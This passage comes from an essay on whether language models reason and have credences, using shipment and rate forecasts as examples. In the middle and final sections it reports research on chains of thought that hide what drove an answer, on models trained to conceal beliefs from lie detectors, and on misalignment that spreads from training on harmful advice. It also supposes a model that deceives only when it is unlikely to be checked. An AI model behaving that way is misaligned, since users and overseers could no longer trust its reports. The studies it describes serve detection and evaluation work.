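The strongest evidence for brittleness came from adding an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Remarks like this reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and showing the models worked examples with similar distractions did not solve the problem. Długosz and colleagues did not retest this part, although it matters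 most for forecasting because a news search returns many irrelevant facts.

#### Puzzles that get longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study, tested models that write long chains of thought on four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could control. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 8 disks need 255. A program checked every move.

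Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 disks, but the models began to fail at around 8, and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. In a second puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be together. Claude failed with three pairs, although the solution takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger versions of this puzzle were rare on the web.

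Accumulated errors may explain part of the collapse. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will finish 5 disks 73% of the time, 8 disks 8% of the time and 10 disks almost never, even though its ability to choose a move stays the same. This wouldn't explain why the chains of thought became shorter, or why Claude made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

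*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, identified a clear error in the study. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded in fewer than 5,000 tokens. However, he ran only a few trials, and a model could write the program from memory because it is a standard textbook exercise.

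Lawsen's other explanation is that models stop early to avoid very long answers. His evidence for this comes from a replication posted on social media. The output limit left room for solutions with about 12 disks, so it can't explain failures at 8 or 9. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran both puzzles. Models still had trouble at about 8 disks even when they could give the solution in stages, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions.

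Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, and some have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But models can still be brittle. In Andrews and Sarkar's 2026 experiment, a remark about coffee made a model's probabilities less coherent.

The argument's first premise is weak. People also do better on familiar problems, make more mistakes with large numbers and are misled by irrelevant details, and we don't conclude from this that they can't reason. Brittleness is good evidence that a method is unreliable outside familiar cases. To show that models don't reason at all, a sceptic would need to find that they do no better than guessing on new versions of a problem, and they did much better.

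### The argument from unfaithful explanations

If a model's written reasoning produced its answer, the reasoning should mention whatever determined that answer. Experiments show that it often omits a deciding factor. Sceptics conclude that the model reached its answer in some other way and that the written steps only imitate reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed GPT-3.5 and an early Claude several worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" on a new question, even when it was wrong. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models defended the option they chose with plausible arguments about its content. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned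 the source of the bias.

Researchers at Anthropic applied the same idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39%.

Another way to test faithfulness is to measure how much each written step affects the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that beyond a certain point in the chains, further steps had almost no effect or a harmful one. That point came at the fifth of six steps on school mathematics, and between the 11th and the 16th of 16 on logic puzzles. In one model, the later steps interfered with a correct answer that the network had already computed. But the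 early and middle steps generally did influence the answer, which they wouldn't have if the whole chain were for show.

The argument conflates two claims, that a model reasoned and that it fully reported its reasoning. People often fail to report their own reasoning fully. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, published in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and none of them mentioned its position. Something very similar happened with option "(A)". The shoppers' invented reasons don't show that they never reason.

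#### What this means for a forecast's rationale

A shipper can use a model's rationale in two ways. She can treat it as an argument and check whether the dockworkers really are about to vote and whether a strike would make a delay as likely as the model estimated. These checks work even if the vote didn't influence the model's estimate. She can also treat the rationale as an account of how the model reached its estimate, and expect the forecast to change if the vote is called off, but an unfaithful rationale will mislead her about this.

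She can test for this by changing the stated reason. In the earlier example, the risk of lateness was 55% with a strike and 5% without one, which gave 30% overall. If she tells the model in a new chat that the union has cancelled the vote and ruled out a strike, the forecast should fall to about 5%. If it stays near 30%, the vote didn't produce it. She can also remove something from the prompt that the rationale doesn't mention, such as a market price or her own opinion, and see whether the forecast changes.

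Training that rewards a model only for accurate forecasts does not directly reward faithful rationales. A fluent rationale may still make a user more confident in the forecast. It is sensible to base that confidence on the model's record with similar questions and to use the rationale mainly as a list of claims to check.

### The argument from simulated judgment

Judging something means applying standards to evidence about it. The objection is that language models instead produce verdicts from associations between words, so their verdicts only look like judgments, even when they agree with an expert's.

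Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tested this on news websites. They gave six models the text of 2,286 home pages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, then compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets against published criteria. The models identified 85–97% of the unreliable outlets. They were less consistent on the reliable ones, and two models rated about a third of these unreliable. The models misjudged reliable outlets on the political right more often than those in the centre or on the left.

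The researchers then gave the models only each outlet's web address, and their scores fell only slightly. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it could read the page, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77, compared with 0.79.

In a further experiment, 50 people and a set of agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure. They chose five of six criteria and ranked them, read a home page and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Nearly all the people and agents put factual accuracy first. The agents usually ranked transparency about ownership in their top three, while people often put it last and gave more weight to tone and writing style.

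Loru and colleagues conclude that the models rely on lexical associations and statistical patterns. As one of the team said in Scientific American, "Where a human judges, a model correlates." They call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia".

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The models may have rated famous newspapers using what they already knew about them, as a media scholar could do from the address alone, or they may have repeated ratings from their training text. The experiment can't show which. Much of the evidence about the models' criteria also comes from keywords and rankings that the models produced. If a model's written explanations don't reliably show how it reached its answer, they don't reliably show whether it relied on word associations either.

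The comparison with people also poses a problem for the argument. On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups assessed, people's verdicts had essentially no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents did better, but mostly by rating nearly every outlet unreliable. They flagged all the unreliable outlets, but also 77% of those that people considered reliable. Neither group is a good example of sound judgment, and 27 outlets is a small sample.

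The errors about right-leaning outlets are better evidence for Loru and colleagues' view. A model that applied standards of accuracy and transparency wouldn't need to treat political vocabulary as a sign of unreliability. A forecaster could make a similar mistake by raising the probability of a war because the articles about it sound alarming. Rewriting the articles in a neutral tone with the same facts would test for this.

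Human forecasters, however, also use correlations when they make judgments. A superforecaster who notes that the bank cut rates at 12 of its last 60 meetings is using a correlation, and judging how far it applies to March. A useful test of a model is whether its forecast reflects reasons why the usual pattern might fail this time.

### Block's look-up machine

All four arguments concern how a model gets its answers. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that this matters even if the answers are good.

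Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as good as a thoughtful person's, but Block held that it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand. If he is right, even perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, because the process that produces it also matters.

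A language model can't look up every reply in a stored table, because the table would be far too large. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, with only two sensible choices for each. There are then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, or about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a network with trillions of parameters could store only a tiny share of the answers. It has to compute replies to new prompts using methods that apply to many cases, though those methods could still be crude.

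When a model forecasts a rate decision that a central bank hasn't made yet, it can't have stored the outcome, because no text contains it. This is the main reason unresolved questions appeal to people who suspect that models succeed by memory.

But a machine can forecast an unresolved event without reasoning about it. Block's programmers could have stored a superforecaster's probability for every possible question and every possible set of news reports. Their machine would be as accurate as the superforecaster, but only because of the superforecaster's reasoning. A real system can do something similar on a small scale by copying the current market price. A program that gives every dramatic event a 5% chance will also do quite well on many sets of questions. Testing a model on unresolved events therefore ensures that it can't look up a stored outcome, but it could still be copying other people's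 forecasts or applying a simple rule.

A better test is to ask the model about events that have no market price or published forecast, so it has no opinions to copy, and compare its answers with the simple rule of always predicting the base rate. If the model does better over many questions, it must have extracted something useful from the evidence. Whether this counts as reasoning depends on how well the model handles evidence that changes in unfamiliar ways.

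### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics provides a test that rules out borrowed answers more completely. If a problem has been open for decades, neither the training data nor expert consensus contains a correct proof. A proof also has to be right at every step, so a plausible imitation is not enough. Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts one only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

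In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the permanent, one way of combining the numbers in a table, can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, although the determinant, a very similar quantity, can. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes, also passed Lean that month, according to the mathematician Sophie Huiberts.

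This meets Mirzadeh and colleagues' definition of reasoning, since the systems used logical steps to reach a goal that nobody had reached before. The systems probably produced many failed attempts too, but random attempts wouldn't have been enough. If a proof has 500 steps, with ten plausible options at each, the chance of guessing that particular proof is 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, so something in the system must favour promising steps. The proofs may also combine ideas from earlier papers, as mathematicians' proofs do.

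These proofs refute the general form of the argument from training, because no system built on a text predictor could have produced them if training on text made reasoning impossible. A defender could reply that the companies added rewards for correct answers and programs that organise the search. That reply leaves only the narrower claim that pre-training alone isn't enough, which doesn't apply to the systems people use. The proofs also refute the strongest conclusion drawn from brittleness, that the models can only reproduce familiar solutions.

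The systems' mathematical results are weaker evidence about forecasting. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how the system found it, and a wrong attempt wastes only time. Nobody can check a 30% forecast of a late shipment in this way. The forecaster also has to decide which facts matter, how reliable they are and what it may have missed, none of which Lean can test. Mathematical ability is different from forecasting ability. For example, the systems failed to foresee how soon AI would solve a Millennium Problem.

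### A forecaster who changed his mind

In July 2025, de Neufville published a post titled *Language Models Still Can't Forecast* in *Telling the Future*. He thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge. The record at the time supported his view. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters still outperformed the leading models, though by a modest margin. It also quoted Nate Silver's prediction that AI would need another 10 to 15 years to catch up, and Tyler Cowen's that it would take one or two.

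By August 2026, de Neufville had reversed his view. He cited the solution of important open problems in mathematics as one reason, and wrote that forecasting agents were "no longer just roleplaying" and could reason through questions like a skilled human forecaster. His work with the forecasting company Preseen gave him a reason to favour that conclusion, but he is also a human forecaster who had publicly argued the opposite. His change of mind is most useful for showing which evidence can persuade an informed sceptic. The evidence itself matters more, especially the Forecasting Research Institute's July finding of likely parity and the later contests with professionals.

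The inference from mathematics to forecasting is the weakest part of de Neufville's case. It answers his earlier objection that models couldn't produce new insights, but not the concern that models misjudge people and institutions. He still thinks their judgment is generally worse than ours because they lack the tacit knowledge that comes from living, though he expects speed and thorough analysis to make up for much of this.

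He also lists remaining faults. Agents can't read some web pages that people can. They sometimes misapply probability, are overconfident in their own reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make. He adds that human forecasters have most of these problems too.

Several narrower objections still stand after the evidence of 2026. A model may reason soundly in one case and fail in a slightly different one, so it needs a track record on questions like those its users ask. Its rationale may omit what determined the figure. Its forecast may only restate a market's estimate, and its success can't show that it understands "strike" or "late" as people do. Bender and Gebru's paper raises a further problem that better reasoning wouldn't solve, which is that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for its truth. A shipper who loses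 60 because of a bad forecast can ask a human adviser to answer for it, but with a model she needs to know which company, if any, will do so.

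## Whether a language model has degrees of belief

Printing "70%" in answer to a question about a late shipment does not by itself make a language model 70% confident, though people readily say that it is. A weather app also prints percentages, and few people think the app is confident of anything. If the model is 70% confident, something beyond the printed text must make that true, and philosophers disagree about what.

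### Credence as a disposition to act

In the 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring people's beliefs by what they do. His example is a traveller at a crossroads who has chosen a road but isn't sure it is the right one. The less sure she is, the further she will go across the fields to ask someone who knows. Suppose the wrong road would add 60 minutes to her journey, and she would spend at most 18 minutes on the detour to ask. Her credence that she is on the wrong road is then 18/60, or 30%. The shipper's insurance decision used the same arithmetic in reverse, to get from a probability to a choice.

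On this account, a credence is a disposition to act and to bet, so measuring it requires some idea of what the person wants. For example, a traveller who enjoys walking might make the same detour with no doubts at all. By 1929, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey had replaced his psychological reading of these numbers with one that treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On this later reading, the main question is whether the same numbers fit all of a person's choices.

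Ramsey's method is hard to apply to a system that only answers questions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that anyone can offer a model a bet, but the model can't receive the winnings, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. Writing "I would take that bet" is just another answer. Researchers can still check whether one probability fits many of a model's answers, or look for the belief inside the network.

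### Literal claims and doubtful measurements

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that researchers who write about a model's confidence generally mean it literally. "The model is 70% confident" can't just be shorthand for a token probability, because researchers attribute confidence about who directed a film as well as about which word comes next. They also seem to mean more than that the model can be made to produce a useful 70%, whatever lies behind the figure. They say they want honest models, and some of them warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, which makes sense as a warning only if a model's confidence is different from the figures it gives.

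This argument establishes what researchers mean, but they could all be wrong. Keeling and Street take a credence to be an internal state that helps cause behaviour, as it does in people, though computation might produce it instead of brain tissue. The best argument for such states is that they would explain what models can do. For example, a model can navigate a simulated place with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. Statistical patterns in language might also explain this. Keeling and Street conclude that model credences are plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive.

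They also doubt that researchers could measure credences if models had them. A stated figure is randomly sampled and could have been different. The share of "Yes" answers over many runs depends on settings the operator chooses, such as the temperature. Rescaling the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" leaves out other reasonable answers, such as "probably". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine the two into one credence.

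The objection about random draws is weaker than it looks. A bathroom scale that varies by half a kilo still measures weight, and if nearly all of a model's answers fall between 68% and 72%, any one of them is close to the middle. Keeling and Street accept that human reports also vary this way. Their stronger objection is that nobody had explained why the middle of the range should be the model's credence rather than just a figure that often follows such questions in text.

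### One number behind many answers

Interpretationists think a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when its actions are predictable enough on the assumption that it is rational and has them, so beliefs don't have to be hidden inside the system. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes this definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman and turns it into an experiment.

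In the study, nine models were each given 500 cases in each of three areas. They had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each case came with 16 separate prompts. The model had to give a probability in one, a judgment on a five-step scale in two, and a decision in the other 13. Most of the decision prompts posed the same choice in different words. For example, in one the model was told to act if the probability was above one third, in another a missed case counted as twice as bad as a false alarm, and in a third the model was offered a bet that would win 2 points if the event happened and lose 1 if it didn't. In all three, acting is worthwhile only if the probability is above one third.

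The researchers then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision, they fitted

log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z)

with b above zero, so a higher z always makes acting more likely. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. In the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together.

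Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often needed a higher z to act when the prompt described the choice as a bet. This effect of wording largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds the researchers plotted.

These results partly answer Keeling and Street. If a strong model's "70%" were only a figure that sounds right after a question, it would be surprising if that figure predicted the model's decisions in prompts that never ask for one. A simpler explanation, though, is that the model uses a rule that turns the patient record into a score, such as "older patients are at higher risk". All 16 prompts contained the same record, so any such rule would also make the answers fit one number. An interpretationist can accept this and reply that a system which extracts a score from medical records, game transcripts and descriptions of experiments, and then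 uses it to choose sensibly, is doing what believers do. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs.

### Standards for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside, because researchers can read and alter every number in a network, which they can't do with a brain. They propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

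- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model should know. If it represents credences, it does well under a proper scoring rule.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys the laws of logic and probability, and it stays the same when someone rewords the sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its answers.

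It is hardest to check that a model uses an internal state as a belief. Suppose a model has to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple before going out in the rain. A researcher finds the internal state that seems to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and pushes it towards false. If the model then switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief.

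A probe can meet one standard and fail the others. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones and got high accuracy on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". In *Still No Lie Detector*, Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had apparently learned a property that matched truth only in the original sentences. Probes trained for coherence also failed on negations. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that properties other than truth can be coherent too, such as being believed by most Westerners.

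Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are more optimistic. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they review several philosophical theories of what it takes for a state to represent something, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. But a state could represent the world without being a degree of belief. Keeling and Street note that a probe could also predict truth from a model's desires, if what it wanted to be true happened to match what was true.

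Forecasts are a particularly hard case for probes. Researchers need settled facts to train and test a probe, and Herrmann and Levinstein list future events among the subjects that can't be used. A probe that works on capital cities would have to work on a rate decision too, which would require a high degree of uniformity across subjects. It would also have to distinguish 30% from 60%, while most of this research only separates true from false. Damani and colleagues' probe produced graded confidence, but its calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions. Once events resolved, researchers could check whether a probe's figures were good forecasts, but this wouldn't show that the figures were the model's own credences, because a probe can extract information that the model never uses.

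### The forecaster as a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) instead describes a model's apparent beliefs as part of a role. A model trained on human text continues a conversation as some character would. For example, a model with training data from before the 2022 football World Cup says that France are the champions. According to the paper, the model is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person in 2018 who would believe this, and doesn't literally believe it itself. Similarly, a forecast of 70% would be what a careful forecaster would say, but there would be no forecaster behind the role, which the paper calls "role-play all the way down".

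In the game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a language model may not choose an object at all and may just give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, all of which fit the earlier answers. Similarly, a model might not have settled on a probability until it prints one.

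Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could settle on the object by writing it in hidden notes. Many current systems do something similar. For example, Murphy's forecasting agent writes down a probability with its reasons and works from that record at the next step. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models straight out of pre-training, and they say it is unclear how further training affects their account.

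Later writers have been more willing to speak of beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to attribute undemanding mental states such as beliefs to models. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the systems people talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". These terms let him discuss how a model behaves without deciding whether it really has beliefs.

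#### What happens inside a model that plays a role

If a language model only ever plays roles, we might expect a new role to change what it treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They used a truth probe to read the model's response to false claims the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." They also had the model assert these claims in character and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

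The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

| Training | Rise in the probe's reading of false claims | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 example answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training on bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% |

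The last row covers a model trained on narrowly harmful examples, which can make a model malicious in general, rather than one trained to be a historical character. The false claims in this row denied or praised historical atrocities. Telling the model to be Darwin, without further training, made it identify as Darwin every time but barely changed which claims the probe classified as true. Telling a model to play a role therefore seems to leave its usual view of the facts unchanged, while deeper training can begin to change it.

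This depends on the probe measuring truth and not something else. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters who deny established facts. Several did worse than chance when true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction. In another test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answer was either "(13)", which is right but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. In Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers that followed the instruction as more truthful, because they had learned to detect compliance.

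One of the probes that did badly was similar to the one Sturgeon and colleagues used. They had checked that theirs still separated true from false statements in a chat format, and the model's readiness to back down is consistent with their result, so it is probably not just an artefact. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe with examples in which the instructions required a false answer. In the role-play tests, it ranked true answers above false ones at least 90% of the time in all three models they studied.

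Beliefs are even harder to detect in models trained to hide them. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such models and found that every detector based on internal activity or token probabilities did much worse on them than on models only told to lie. A judge that read the chain of thought still reached 82% accuracy, partly because Cooney had used the chain of thought to verify the hidden beliefs. Any test of a belief detector has this problem, since the tester needs some other way to know what the model believes.

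### Three test cases

#### A weather formula

A program could read the air pressure, calculate the chance of rain, and switch off the garden sprinkler whenever that chance is above 50%. That chance predicts everything the program does, so the program would do perfectly on Smolin and Wilder's test. An interpretationist can reply that attributing beliefs to the program adds nothing, because the pressure reading predicts the sprinkler just as well. No similarly simple measurement predicts the behavior of a language model across tasks as different as kidney disease and the game Werewolf.

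Herrmann and Levinstein's standards rule out the formula more directly, because it gives no probability for "rain and a late train" or for any subject other than rain. Since their standards come in degrees, the more subjects a program covered, the closer it would come to having beliefs. Someone who thinks that belief requires wanting something, as Ramsey's traveller wants to arrive, would say that extra subjects make no difference.

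#### Thirty per cent in one session, sixty in another

If a person said in the morning that a shipment had a 30% chance of being late, then said 60% in the afternoon with no news in between, we might doubt that she had a settled view. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to apply the same standard to models, which normally carry no memory from one session to the next. They leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time.

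Smolin and Wilder studied where such differences come from. They had two models each reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the 25 answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the model focuses on a possible strike in one session and on the port's good record in the other, 30% and 60% may both be sincere conclusions.

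One way to test this is to offer each session a bet that wins 2 if the shipment is late and loses 1 if it isn't. If the chance of a late shipment is 30%, the bet loses 0.1 on average, and if it is 60%, the bet gains 0.8. If the 30% session declines and the 60% session accepts, and they keep differing in this way on other questions, each figure predicts its own session's choices. If the choices are unrelated to the figures, neither figure is a credence in Ramsey's sense.

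It is also unclear which system would hold these credences. Chalmers ties quasi-beliefs to a conversation and its memory, so two sessions can disagree without contradiction, as two people can. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) also consider that the mind, if there is one, may be a persona belonging to the model as a whole. Two sessions that disagreed would then presumably reflect one inconsistent assistant. Smolin and Wilder's results lie somewhere between these views, because answers from one line of reasoning helped to predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than answers from the same line.

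#### An overconfident pundit

Suppose a model normally gives a 70% probability that a shipment will be late, but gives 95% when told to play an overconfident pundit. In that role, it would also accept a bet that wins 1 if the shipment is late and loses 4 if it isn't, which is worth taking only above 80%. Within the role, 95% predicts the model's behaviour better than 70% does.

Over a longer stretch, 70% may better describe the model's belief. If the model backs down when challenged and returns to 70% once the role ends, the simplest explanation is that it is 70% confident and is following an instruction to exaggerate. We would say the same of a human actor. The Darwin experiment supports this explanation for light role play, though it used settled facts rather than forecasts. The explanation fits less well after deeper training, because the model defends the character's claims and the internal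 readings begin to change.

Shanahan and colleagues could object that the ordinary assistant is also a role, so there is no more reason to treat its 70% as what the model really thinks than a probability it gives in another role. Von Klinski and colleagues use the default assistant as their reference point for safety reasons, since a falsehood can harm a user equally whether or not the model was playing a role. They do not argue that the default assistant is the model's true self.

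### Whether a user needs to know

For most purposes, the shipper doesn't need to know whether the model has degrees of belief. She needs to know how often shipments are late when the model gives a probability of 30%, and she can learn that from its record. Training on outcomes also pushes the stated probability towards the frequency of such events, whether or not the model believes anything. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) compares learning from a chatbot to learning from fiction, which can teach a reader true things even though nobody is asserting them.

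Honesty is more difficult, because it ordinarily means saying what one believes. Suppose an insurance company's assistant gives shippers a 30% chance of delay, while the same model plans the company's reserves as if the chance were 5%. A long record of such shipments would eventually show that one figure is wrong, since about 30 in 100 should be late if the first is right and about 5 if the second is. A shipper who asks today has no such record, so she would want to know that the model uses the same figure elsewhere.

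An auditor could use Smolin and Wilder's method to investigate that, checking whether a single probability fits both the advice and the planning. A mismatch would be a good reason to distrust the advice, whether the model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Agreement would be less conclusive, because a model trained to deceive might behave consistently whenever it was likely to be checked.

Bengio and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining an honest predictor by what its answers depend on rather than by what it believes. The weather formula is also honest by that definition, but it would not be if someone added ten points to its chance of rain in order to sell umbrellas.
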